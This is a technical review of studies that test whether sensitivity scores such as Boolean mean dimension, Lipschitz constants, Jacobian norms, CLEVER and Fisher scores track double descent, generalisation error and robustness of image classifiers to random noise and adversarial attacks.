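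The evidence from clean labels comes only from random feature models. Demyanenko and colleagues note that standard training methods regularise networks implicitly and can greatly reduce both peaks. They added label noise to the two-layer network and ResNet18 to restore the peaks, so their results don't show whether BMD peaks clearly in a deep network trained on clean labels.

They ran two more experiments on random feature models with clean labels, this time using all ten digits. In the first, with 200 training digits, a stronger penalty on large weights flattened the BMD peak, as the theory of these models predicts. In the second, adding training examples moved both peaks to larger widths, because a model needs more features to memorise more digits. A width that is past the threshold for a small training set can therefore fall short of it for a large one.

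### Starting from a bad solution

Width affects many properties of a network at once, so Demyanenko and colleagues also ran an experiment at a fixed width. They used "adversarial initialisation", which starts training from a deliberately bad point and involves no attack or change to the input images.

One experiment used a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden units, trained first on MNIST digits with completely random labels and then for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on 20,000 correctly labelled digits. Only the length of the first phase varied. Averaged over 15 runs, a longer first phase led to higher final test error and higher final BMD.

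This is useful evidence because the architecture and the final training data were the same throughout. It also complicates using BMD to test how close a network is to the threshold. The network has about 795,000 parameters, or 40 per training example, so it is far beyond the threshold, yet its BMD still rose. A high BMD can therefore come from a bad training history as well as from a network being just wide enough to fit its data.

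The experiment doesn't establish that high BMD causes test error. Memorising random labels could leave the network with large weights that raise both.

### Lipschitz scores along the same curve

In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) ran a similar test with scores based on derivatives. They trained convolutional networks and ResNet18s at widths from 1 to 64, where width is the number of feature maps in the first stage. They left out batch normalisation and weight decay, common techniques that could have hidden the effect. They trained some networks with 20% label noise, but used clean labels for the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100.

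Their main score is the root mean square, over all training images, of the spectral norm of the raw-score Jacobian. They call this the "empirical Lipschitz constant", although it averages over images instead of taking the largest value. In every setting, the score rose until the interpolation threshold and then fell, much like test error. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern. In transformers trained to translate text, the gradient of the loss also peaked near the threshold.

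Among networks of the same depth and design, the product of the layers' spectral norms peaked there too, even though it is a loose bound. This held for both the convolutional networks and the ResNets. The result matters more for an evaluator without data.

Khromov and Singh found the same pattern independently. They trained convolutional networks of 16 widths on CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, and repeated each run four times. The largest Jacobian norm over the training images, the average norm and the weights-only bound all rose with width up to the threshold and fell beyond it. The peak therefore doesn't depend on Gamba and colleagues' choice to average over images. Khromov and Singh saw similar trends in fully connected networks and vision transformers, and with squared error in place of cross-entropy. Explicit regularisation weakened the peaks in the test loss and the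 Lipschitz bounds.

These experiments use training conditions that bring out double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* points out that scaling studies of vision transformers generally don't show it. A developer who trains a series of models in the usual way may find no peak in either test error or sensitivity.

### Why sensitivity might peak at the threshold

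Gamba and colleagues explain the peak by connecting a network's sensitivity to its inputs with its sensitivity to its weights. Suppose the first step of a network multiplies an input x by a weight w, and the output rises by g for each unit increase in the product. The output rises by wg per unit of x and by xg per unit of w. If w is 2, x is 0.5 and g is 3, these rates are 6 and 1.5. The input sensitivity is w/x times the weight sensitivity, so a network that barely responds to small changes in its weights also barely responds to small changes in its input, unless its first-layer weights are large compared with the input.

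For a full network the relationship becomes an upper limit:

mean squared input gradient ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest squared input length) × mean squared weight gradient

Here ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm of the first layer, and the means are over the training examples. With squared error, once a network fits its data, the mean squared gradient of its output with respect to the weights is approximately the curvature of the training loss, which describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from the solution. A flat solution therefore limits how sensitive the network can be to its input.

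Gamba and colleagues measured the curvature and found that it also peaked near the threshold. However, they trained their image networks with cross-entropy, while the formula linking sensitivity to curvature assumes squared error. The formula also gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, so sensitivity can be low even when curvature is high.

The limit applies at the training images. To explain why sensitivity stays low elsewhere in large networks, Gamba and colleagues looked at how far training moves the weights. Networks start with small weights and low sensitivity. A network near the threshold needs many epochs to fit the last training examples, and its sensitivity keeps growing during those epochs. A much wider network fits them sooner, and its weights change less. The relative change in the weights peaked near the threshold in every layer of the convolutional networks and in most ResNet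 layers. Similarly, a random feature model that can only just fit its data needs large weights.

Khromov and Singh offer another argument, based on how much a network's predictions vary between training runs with different starting weights. This variation is one component of the test loss, and they prove that it cannot exceed a constant plus a multiple of squared Lipschitz constants. The argument fits Cheng and Spiegel's finding that averaging several sampled networks largely removes the test-loss peak, because averaging cancels differences between the networks. But Khromov and Singh's bound is again an upper limit, so a high Lipschitz constant doesn't have to produce a high test loss.

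### More label noise can lower sensitivity

Khromov and Singh argue that more label noise raises a network's sensitivity only while the network can still memorise the noise. Memorising it can mean giving neighbouring images different labels, which requires the network's output to change sharply between them.

Their example is a task with one input, where each label is randomly +1 or −1. A network too small to memorise the labels does best by predicting 0 everywhere. That function is flat, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but its predictions are useless.

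The experiment used convolutional networks of many widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. At a fixed width, the largest Jacobian norm rose as more labels were shuffled, then fell once the network could no longer memorise them. Wider networks reached this turning point at a higher percentage of shuffled labels. At every percentage, the norm also rose and then fell as the networks became wider.

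The clearest evidence that sensitivity can change without test error comes from the runs with fully shuffled labels. A ten-class network trained on such labels should do no better than chance, so its error rate on correctly labelled test images should be about 90% at any width. Yet Khromov and Singh found that very wide networks fitted random labels more smoothly than narrower ones. An evaluator who saw only the sensitivity scores would prefer the widest network, although its test error should be no lower.

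### Correlations across different designs

Choosing between networks in practice often means comparing different depths, activations and training methods. Novak and colleagues tested whether sensitivity scores follow test error across such differences. They trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen settings, including widths up to 65,536 and depths up to 65 layers. For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, they kept 2,160 networks that classified every training image correctly.

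They measured the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. When training accuracy is 100%, the gap equals the test error rate. On all four image datasets they studied, networks with a larger Jacobian norm, measured on the class probabilities at test images, tended to have a larger gap.

Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. They replaced random labels with correct ones, added shifted and flipped copies of the training images, replaced a saturating activation with ReLU, or trained on small batches instead of the whole dataset at once. Each change tended to reduce both the gap and the Jacobian norm. Differences in width and depth therefore cannot explain the whole correlation.

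In *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020) extended the comparison to convolutional networks, including VGGs and ResNets. They added random noise to each image, averaged the resulting changes in the raw class scores, and used the variance of that average as the sensitivity score. Among networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the logarithms of sensitivity and test loss was 0.97.

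They found weaker correlations when they compared two VGGs and two ResNets with test accuracies of up to 87%:

| Score | Correlation with test loss | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Response to noise, raw scores | 0.648 | 0.085 seconds |
| Jacobian norm, raw scores | 0.414 | 1.165 seconds |
| Response to noise, probabilities | 0.381 | 0.086 seconds |
| Jacobian norm, probabilities | 0.116 | 1.166 seconds |

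A correlation of 0.648 accounts for 42% of the variation in test loss, and one of 0.116 accounts for about 1%. The weakest score in this table is the one Novak and colleagues found useful for fully connected networks, and they found a network's raw outputs less predictive than its probabilities. Forouzesh and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to overconfidence, which shrinks the probability Jacobian even when the prediction is wrong.

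The difference may also come from what each group predicted. Novak and colleagues predicted a gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the test loss, which depends on the scale of the network's raw outputs. Forouzesh and colleagues calculate that dividing these outputs by a constant a leaves the accuracy unchanged, but divides the loss by about a and their sensitivity score by a². In their approximate theory, the loss grows as the square root of the sensitivity score. Networks that made identical mistakes but had differently scaled outputs would therefore fall on the predicted line, so some of the 0.97 correlation may reflect output scale instead of the number of errors.

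Averaging the class scores before computing the variance creates another problem. The average measures changes that all the classes share, which do not affect the prediction. A network with two scores, x and −x, would have a sensitivity of zero however much noise changed each score. The method can work only if noise affects the class scores in largely unrelated ways.

Forouzesh and colleagues found that the sensitivity of untrained networks predicted their test loss after training, but only when the networks had unscaled random starting weights and no batch normalisation, dropout or max-pooling. The usual initialisation methods scale the weights so that sensitivity starts at the same level whatever the network's width, which removes the differences the prediction relied on.

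Neither group tested a network-only score, because both measured sensitivity at real images from the task. The images needed no labels, and Forouzesh and colleagues got almost the same values from training images as from test images, but an auditor without any data could not repeat either measurement. In these studies, the evidence for BMD and for the weights-only Lipschitz bound comes from networks that share a design. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) derives an error bound from a sensitivity term and the dimension of a network's internal representations. In its experiments, the dimension tracked generalisation error, but the paper still describes reliable estimation of Lipschitz constants in deep networks as an open problem.

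### Sensitivity and error during training

An untrained network typically has a low Lipschitz constant and guesses at random. It has to become more sensitive to tell the classes apart. In Gamba and colleagues' experiments, the empirical Lipschitz constant rose throughout training, while test error fell rapidly during the first 100 epochs for convolutional networks and the first 400 for ResNets. In wide networks, test error later rose and then fell again, so sensitivity increased during both declines in error.

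Khromov and Singh measured how large the increase can be. They trained two fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small dataset in which each example is a list of 40 numbers. The table shows how many times larger each bound was after training than before:

| Hidden width | Lower bound | Upper bound from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 | 66 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 10 |

A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest sensitivity would therefore tend to choose one from before the network had learned much. Comparisons across widths have the same problem, because very narrow networks also have low scores and high test errors. Novak and colleagues avoided it by keeping only networks that fitted their training data, and Forouzesh and colleagues restricted their claims to networks with a training loss near zero. An auditor who has the network but not its training data cannot check either condition.

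Reducing sensitivity can also leave test error almost unchanged. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) added a penalty on a Lipschitz bound when training networks on simulated regression problems. The penalty cut input sensitivity by about 56%, while average test error rose by about 2%. If high sensitivity had been the main cause of error in those networks, such a large cut should have made them more accurate.

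### What a peak can locate

A peak in sensitivity across networks of different widths can show roughly where the interpolation threshold is, which is hard to work out from the architecture alone. Khromov and Singh's rule for cross-entropy puts the threshold where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10. In Gamba and colleagues' experiments with 20% label noise, the narrowest networks to fit the data were a convolutional network of width 14, with about 76,000 parameters, and a ResNet18 of width 5, with about 69,000. For squared error with ten classes, Khromov and Singh's rule gives a threshold ten times higher, because each example then requires ten exact outputs.

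A single network's score is much less informative than the whole curve. Away from the peak, a small network that underfits can have the same BMD as a large one that has passed the threshold and predicts well. The height of the curve also varies with the task, label noise and input scaling, so no fixed value of BMD separates overfitted networks from the rest.

Few evaluators both need the whole curve and can measure it. A developer who trains a network at a dozen widths has the training data and can find the threshold directly by looking for the smallest network with no training errors. An outside auditor may lack the data but usually receives only one network. The peak would be most useful to someone who has a published series of models in several widths but not their training set, and only if the publisher trained them with little regularisation and without early stopping.

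## Does a higher mean dimension go with lower robustness?

In the one experiment that directly compares Boolean mean dimension (BMD) with robustness, networks with a higher BMD were less robust to random pixel changes. The experiment didn't test adversarial perturbations, and its design can't separate the effect of BMD from that of test error.

### The pixel-flip experiment

Demyanenko and colleagues trained two-layer networks of many widths to recognise the ten MNIST digits, using 20,000 images with 20% label noise. They repeated the experiment 40 times. For each test digit that a network classified correctly, they flipped the signs of randomly chosen pixels until the prediction changed. They measured robustness as the average number of flips this took.

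Pixel values run from −1 to +1, so a flip turns a black pixel white or a white one black. Most flips add white specks because most of an MNIST image is black background.

BMD and the flip count moved in opposite directions as width changed, and BMD was highest at the width where the flip count was lowest. Demyanenko and colleagues call the relationship strong, but they present it as two averaged curves and give no correlation coefficient.

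The procedure flips pixels at random instead of searching for the ones that matter most, so it is not a worst-case attack. Demyanenko and colleagues describe the result in their abstract as robustness to adversarial attacks, but in the introduction to their experiments they accurately refer to "random perturbations".

The difference can be large. Suppose images have 784 pixels, each +1 or −1, and we flip pixels in random order without repeats. One classifier uses the sign of a single pixel. Another uses the sign of the sum of 101 pixels, which all have the same value in the image under test.

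| | Uses 1 pixel | Uses 101 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| BMD of the score | 1 | 1 |
| Average number of random flips needed | 392.5 | 392.5 |
| Flips an attacker needs | 1 | 51 |

The first classifier fails once its only pixel is flipped, and the second fails once 51 of its 101 pixels are flipped. When pixels are flipped in random order, both failures happen on average halfway through the 784. BMD and the random-flip count are therefore each the same for both classifiers, although an attacker needs one flip to fool the first and 51 to fool the second.

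The trained networks also differed in how many pixels they relied on. Demyanenko and colleagues mapped each pixel's influence in networks of the same kind. Near the BMD peak, a large share of the central pixels had high influence, while in much narrower and much wider networks, influence was concentrated in fewer pixels. An attacker who can change only a few pixels might therefore do relatively well against networks far from the peak, where random flips work worst.

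### Why BMD should track random flips

BMD is built from the effects of single flips, so a link with random flips is close to a mathematical necessity. Start from an image of random +1 and −1 pixels and flip each pixel with a small probability p. A Fourier term that multiplies k pixels changes sign whenever an odd number of them flip, so terms with more pixels change more often. Averaging over all possible flips gives

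mean squared change in output = 2 Σ cᵤ² (1 − (1 − 2p)^|u|)

where cᵤ and |u| are the coefficients and subset sizes from BMD's Fourier formula. For small p, the bracket is about 2p|u|. Dividing by the output's variance then gives

mean squared change / variance ≈ 4p × BMD

If 1% of the pixels flip (about eight in an MNIST image), the mean squared change is about 4% of the variance for a BMD of 1 and 8% for a BMD of 2.

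With more flips, the approximation overstates the change, because a term that has already been scrambled can't become more random. BMD still limits the ratio, which cannot exceed 2(1 − (1 − 2p)^BMD) for any p below one half. *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for functions that output only +1 or −1, using the largest number of single flips that change the output at any one input instead of an average.

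These formulas apply to random images, whereas the experiment started from real digits. The flip count also depends on the margin, which BMD doesn't measure. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a score measured on random images can predict resistance to noise on real ones, at least among networks that differ only in width. The flips make this prediction easier, because each one makes a digit look a little more like a random image.

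### What the design cannot separate

Changing the width of these networks also changed how well they fitted the noisy labels, and their test error and BMD peaked at nearly the same width. Width, fit to the noisy labels and test error could each explain the low flip count.

For example, fitting the wrong labels could make the decision boundary irregular and bring parts of it close to ordinary test digits. This would raise test error and let a few random flips change a correct prediction. The irregularity alone could also make BMD high.

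The choice of test digits could also contribute. The count includes only digits that the network classified correctly, so each network is tested on a slightly different set. A network with many errors probably also has many predictions that are only just correct, and these would take few flips to change.

Width may affect robustness even when test error does not change. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) used AutoAttack on fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST, and on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Larger networks were more robust, although smaller ones did almost as well on unaltered images. Past the interpolation threshold, BMD falls as width grows, so BMD could correlate with robustness only because both depend on width.

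A partial correlation would show whether BMD still predicts the flip count among networks with the same test error. It is

(r_BC − r_BE × r_CE) / √((1 − r_BE²)(1 − r_CE²))

where r is an ordinary correlation, B is BMD, C is the flip count and E is test error. Suppose BMD and the flip count had a correlation of −0.9. If test error had a correlation of 0.95 with BMD and −0.95 with the flip count, the partial correlation would be 0.03, so BMD would add almost nothing to test error. If those two correlations were 0.7 and −0.7 instead, the partial correlation would be −0.80, and BMD would add a lot. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a strong raw correlation leaves the question open.

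The formula assumes linear relationships, which may not hold across a peak. A simpler check would be to compare two widths with the same test error on opposite sides of the peak, and see whether the one with the higher BMD needs fewer flips. Another would be to compare the 40 runs at a single width. Demyanenko and colleagues' adversarial-initialisation experiment held width fixed, but test error still rose with BMD, and they report no flip counts for those networks.

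### Later tests of related measures

No published study appears to have tested BMD itself against a gradient-based attack in image or language models. The closest experiment is in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), where Deng, Ren and colleagues trained networks to rely on different kinds of interaction and then attacked them with PGD.

Their measure is how much the presence of one input changes the effect of another. They hide an input by replacing it with its average value. The "order" of an interaction is the number of other inputs that remain visible during the measurement. An extra term in the training loss discouraged high-order interactions in some networks, discouraged low-order ones in others, and encouraged middle orders in a third set.

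The networks had five or eight layers and classified rows of data from two tables, Census and Commercial. The PGD attack had an l-infinity limit of 0.6 for Census and 0.2 for Commercial. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent:

| Interactions the network favours | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.40 | 44.65 | 29.76 | 28.86 |
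| No preference imposed | 38.22 | 39.33 | 27.01 | 25.92 |
| Middle-order | 15.93 | 18.10 | 23.70 | 22.55 |
| High-order | 7.31 | 2.02 | 22.00 | 20.58 |

The ranking is the same in all four columns, and Deng and colleagues report that the networks' ordinary test accuracies were close. The result is stronger evidence than the pixel-flip experiment because the attack was deliberate and because differences in test error are unlikely to explain gaps as large as those on Census.

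However, the high-order networks reached almost 100% training accuracy, while the low-order ones stayed well below that, so overfitting could account for some of the difference in robustness. Deng and colleagues used only PGD to attack the networks, so gradient masking might also have made the low-order networks look more robust than they are. Gradient masking can't explain the poor results of the high-order networks, because the attack succeeded against them.

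Interaction order also differs from the size of an interaction in BMD. The function s₁s₂ has a BMD of 2, but its two inputs interact equally strongly whether none or all of the other inputs are visible, so their interaction counts equally towards low and high orders. A product of all the inputs appears only at the highest order. Networks that favour high orders may well have a higher BMD, but Deng and colleagues did not measure BMD.

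*A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same line of research, suggests why high-order interactions might matter. It measured interactions in ImageNet networks before and after PGD attacks. In an ordinary ResNet18, low-order interactions fell slightly, while the average high-order interaction, measured with 95% of the image visible, fell from 0.01 to −0.059. In adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images, low and middle orders accounted for more of the attack's effect. These results describe what an attack changes inside a network, but they don't establish that a score based on interactions can rank networks by robustness.

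*Complexity Matters* (2024) tested "effective dimensionality", a different measure from mean dimension despite the similar name, against stronger attacks. It reports that networks with higher effective dimensionality generally did worse under AutoAttack and PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with exceptions including ResNets on ImageNet and VGG networks on the CIFAR datasets.

Studies that do use Boolean sensitivity have mostly looked at random changes. Vasudeva and colleagues adapted it to images by adding noise to one patch at a time and recording how often the prediction changed. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.083 for a ResNet18 and 0.005 for a small vision transformer with similar training accuracy. The transformer was also more accurate on almost all of the 14 image corruptions tested, such as blur and simulated weather. Training the transformer to be less sensitive improved its accuracy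 on corrupted images, especially those with noise or blur. This is better evidence that sensitivity itself matters than the comparison with the ResNet18, because the architecture stayed the same, but the corruptions were not chosen to fool the network.

Work on language models leaves a similar gap. Vasudeva and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a transformer, was less sensitive to noise in single tokens than an older type of network, the LSTM. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity is a poor summary of transformers because a few tokens have far more influence than the rest. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, the first and last tokens had the most influence. An attacker could concentrate on those tokens, and an average over all tokens would not reveal the weakness. Haris and colleagues propose measuring the response to noise in every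 input at once, but they test whether this helps training, not whether it predicts vulnerability to attack. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) also uses random bit flips to study how transformers learn from noisy inputs.

### A decisive test

A decisive test would compare BMD with robust accuracy under AutoAttack across networks with similar clean test error. The networks should all use the same dataset and input scaling, since BMD depends on both. They should cover several architectures and widths and be trained without label noise.

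The pool of networks should also include adversarially trained ones. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far CIFAR-10 images lie from the decision boundary in standard and adversarially trained ResNets. The training method affected this distance much more than architecture or test accuracy did. A pool of only standard networks would therefore leave out much of the variation that a useful score has to detect.

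The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Measure each network's clean test error, and compare only networks whose errors are within, say, one percentage point of each other. Adversarially trained networks usually make more errors, so some of the standard ones will need to be smaller or trained on less data.
2. Compute BMD from both the raw class scores and the log-probabilities. If only the log-probability version predicts robustness, the network's confidence may be responsible.
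3. Run AutoAttack at several perturbation limits. At the usual limit of 8/255, standard networks typically have a robust accuracy close to zero, which makes it impossible to rank them.
4. Count the random pixel flips each network withstands. If BMD predicts this count but not the AutoAttack results, it is a measure of noise resistance only.
5. Calculate pairwise agreement, the share of network pairs that BMD and AutoAttack put in the same order, where guessing gives about one half.

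The agreement should be reported separately for standard and adversarially trained networks. Suppose the pool has ten of each, and every adversarially trained network is more robust than every standard one. A score that only separated the two groups would rank all 100 mixed pairs correctly, and about half of the other 90 by chance. Its overall agreement would be about 76%, even though it could not identify the more robust of two networks trained the same way.

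## Do gradient-based scores rank networks by their resistance to attacks?

Gradient-based scores rank image classifiers by their resistance to attacks much better than guessing, at least when most of the classifiers were adversarially trained. In the largest comparison, two scores that divide a network's margin by the size of its gradient put about 80% of classifier pairs in the same order as an attack did. The same scores did badly on models that answer in free text, and gradient masking can make any of these scores overstate a network's resistance. Nearly all the evidence comes from real photographs, so it does not show how well the scores would work on generated inputs.

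### Penalising the Jacobian norm

If a large Jacobian norm makes a network vulnerable, reducing the norm should make the network harder to attack. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, tested this idea. They trained networks as usual, then continued the training with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the raw-score Jacobian. Their justification is a lower limit on the distance to a wrong answer, which holds if the network is close to linear around the image:

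distance ≥ margin / (√2 × Frobenius norm)

The gradient of the gap between two class scores is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian, and the length of that difference is at most √2 times the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. For the earlier Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), this maximum is 10. With a margin of 0.6, the limit is therefore 0.6/10 = 0.06, about half the linear estimate of 0.118.

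They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that treats the nearest decision boundary as flat, moves the image towards it, and repeats until the prediction changes. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The DeepFool column shows the average length of the perturbation as a percentage of the image's length.

| Training | Norm at unaltered images | Norm at attacked images | DeepFool perturbation | Test accuracy |
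|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.140 | 0.188 | 20.7% | 99.1% |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 | 22.4% | 99.0% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.032 | 0.055 | 34.2% | 98.4% |
| Both | 0.030 | 0.055 | 36.3% | 98.0% |

The norm at unaltered images and the DeepFool result rank five of the six pairs of networks in the same order. The exception is the pair trained without a Jacobian penalty. There, adversarial training lengthened the DeepFool perturbation by 8% but barely changed the norm at unaltered images. Its effect on the norm appeared only at attacked images, which an evaluator would have to run an attack to get.

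The penalty made the norm 4.4 times smaller but the perturbation only 1.7 times longer. If the margins had stayed the same, the linear formula would predict a much larger increase. The penalty therefore probably shrank the margins too, as scaling down the raw scores would.

On CIFAR-10 the gain was larger. The penalty raised the DeepFool perturbation from 1.2% to 3.4% of the image's length, and adding adversarial training raised it to 6.0%. Test accuracy barely changed, staying between 88.5% and 89.2%. A penalty on the gradient of the loss gave only 1.4%, and a penalty on the differences between the class gradients gave 2.1%.

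The type of attack also mattered. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) changes the most influential pixels one at a time. Against JSMA on MNIST, the Jacobian penalty worked less well than the penalty on the loss gradient. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to the Jacobian penalty concerning changes measured by l2 size, while JSMA limits the number of pixels changed.

This is good evidence that the Jacobian norm is related to robustness, because the penalty changed the norm directly, but it is weaker evidence that the norm can rank networks someone else has trained. The comparison mixes one standard network with defended versions of it, and some of those defences targeted the norm. All three attacks (the third was a single-step attack related to PGD) also use gradients, so gradient masking could have made the penalised networks look more robust than they were.

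### CLEVER: estimating the steepest nearby gradient

A gradient at one image does not show whether the network becomes steeper a short distance away. CLEVER, a score introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), tries to allow for this by sampling gradients around the image. If the gap between the predicted class and a rival is g, and the norm of its gradient never exceeds L within a distance R of the image, then no perturbation shorter than both g/L and R can make the rival win. Nobody knows L for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it:

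1. Draw a batch of random points within distance R of the image and compute the norm of the gap's gradient at each point. The norm is the dual norm for the chosen perturbation limit.
2. Keep the largest value in the batch.
3. Repeat this for many batches to get a list of largest values.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. Extreme value theory uses this distribution for the maxima of quantities that have an upper limit, and one of its parameters is the limit itself.
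5. Divide the margin by the estimated limit. If the result is more than R, report R.

Suppose the margin is 2, R is 1, and the largest values in the batches run from 3.1 to 3.8. The fitted distribution might put the limit at 4.0, which gives a score of 2/4 = 0.5. Using the largest observed value would give 0.53, which is too optimistic if the sample missed steeper points.

The fit can correct for a sample that narrowly misses the steepest point, but not if nothing in the sample indicates that such a point exists. Random points almost never lie in the direction an attacker would choose, so if the gradient becomes steep only in that direction, the sampled values may stay low.

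### When masked gradients mislead the score

A successful attack shows that the smallest harmful perturbation is no larger than the one it found. A security guarantee requires a size below which no perturbation works, and CLEVER was appealing because it seemed to provide one. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER does not provide this guarantee, because "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking makes both attacks and CLEVER overestimate the size of the smallest harmful perturbation.

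Suppose a network rounds every input number to the nearest 0.1 before doing anything else. Its output is then flat except for sudden jumps. The gradient is zero at practically every sampled point, so the estimated limit is zero and the CLEVER score is R, the highest possible. Yet an attacker who tries different inputs may find a jump to a wrong answer close by.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They combined the score with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a technique from research on attacks. BPDA runs the network normally to get its output, but replaces a step that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation when it computes derivatives. In the rounding example, the evaluator could treat the rounded numbers as equal to the original ones, which restores the gradient of the rest of the network.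 Weng and colleagues demonstrated the method on a 121-layer network trained on ImageNet.

CLEVER also avoids one common form of masking because it differentiates raw class scores, which are not affected when an overconfident network's probabilities stop responding to the input. But BPDA helps only if the evaluator finds the step that masks the gradient and chooses a suitable replacement. Even then, the result is an estimate, so Goodfellow's main objection still applies.

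The same problem affects the other gradient-based scores. Masking shrinks a network's Jacobian and Fisher norms, which makes the network look robust. If the gradients are tiny, PGD will fail too, so the score and the attack will agree even if the network is not robust. An evaluator who tests such a score should therefore include an attack that uses no gradients.

Masking can also be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring how much a network masks its gradients, much as validation accuracy is used to gauge overfitting. At present, someone who suspects masking usually has to design a special attack, which is slow and often difficult.

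### A less sensitive classifier and a recent case of masking

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Kai Wang (2026) examined the sensitivity of only a network's final step, which turns internal features into class scores. This step usually computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. The alternative measures how far the features are from a typical example of each class. Wang argues that a given change in the features usually changes this distance by a smaller proportion than it changes the weighted sum.

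One weakness of the argument is that a prediction depends on the absolute differences between the classes' weighted sums. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the sums for wrong classes are typically close to zero, so even a small change in them is proportionally large but may hardly affect those differences.

The experiments give more direct evidence. Wang fitted a hybrid of the two final steps to adversarially trained networks. Robust accuracy rose for every network, by 0.4 to 5.6 percentage points on the CIFAR datasets and by 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

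The less sensitive network was not always the more robust one. When Wang gave one ImageNet network a purely distance-based final step, it became less sensitive, but its robust accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.1%. The distances did not separate the 1,000 classes well enough, and a network can't classify an image correctly under attack if it already misclassifies it without one.

The hybrid also masks gradients. It assigns each image in a batch to a predicted class and averages the features of each class, so a tiny change to an image can switch its assignment and abruptly change the averages. An early version that relied on these averages alone appeared robust, but attacks designed against the original classifier also worked on it. For the final results, Wang therefore attacked two substitute networks with smoother gradients, added the gradient-free Square Attack, and reported the lowest accuracy.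 The study did not test whether a sensitivity score could rank the networks, and every network in its main comparison was adversarially trained.

### The Fisher score against two attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared their Fisher score with attack results on four CIFAR-10 networks. All four appear to have had adversarial training, so the ranking isn't made easier by including a standard network. Each test used 500 real CIFAR-10 images. They ran PGD for 20 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances the length of the perturbation against its effect on the class scores. The success rates below cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

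| Network | Average Fisher norm | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success | Vulnerability predicted from design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 54.6% | 94.8% | Highest |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 23.0% | 89.2% | Third |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 39.4% | 97.0% | Lowest |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 14.3% | 56.0% | Second |

The Fisher norm puts five of the six pairs of networks in the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack and four in the same order as PGD, but a random ordering of the four networks would do at least as well 17% of the time for Carlini–Wagner and 38% of the time for PGD. The average reciprocal of the norm does better, matching all six pairs for Carlini–Wagner and five for PGD, although a few very confident predictions can dominate that average.

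Zhang and colleagues set the PGD results aside because the networks had been trained against a different attack. But an evaluator usually doesn't know which attack a network will face. The vision transformer, ViT-B-16, had the second-lowest Fisher norm but the highest PGD success rate, so a warning based on the norm would have missed the network most vulnerable to PGD.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted a ranking from the networks' designs alone, using upper bounds on how much each type of layer can amplify a change in its input. The bounds suggested that DenseNet121 would be the most vulnerable, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and the vision transformer. In the experiment, VGG16 was by far the hardest to attack. The predicted order was right for three of the six pairs of networks under the Carlini–Wagner attack and two under PGD, which is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues describe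 the predicted trend as largely consistent with their results, but note that trained weights and the data can change the order. The poor prediction is not surprising, because such bounds can exceed the true sensitivity by many orders of magnitude.

VGG16's good result may be partly due to gradient masking. Its average reciprocal Fisher norm was extremely high, which means that its output probabilities barely changed when some images were changed slightly. That could be why PGD often failed. Zhang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack that could have tested this explanation.

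The study's abstract reports a strong correlation with adversarial vulnerability, but the study's correlation coefficients (0.80 to 0.95) compare the Fisher score with a Lipschitz score on the same images. Both scores are computed from the same gradients, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that either one predicts vulnerability to attacks.

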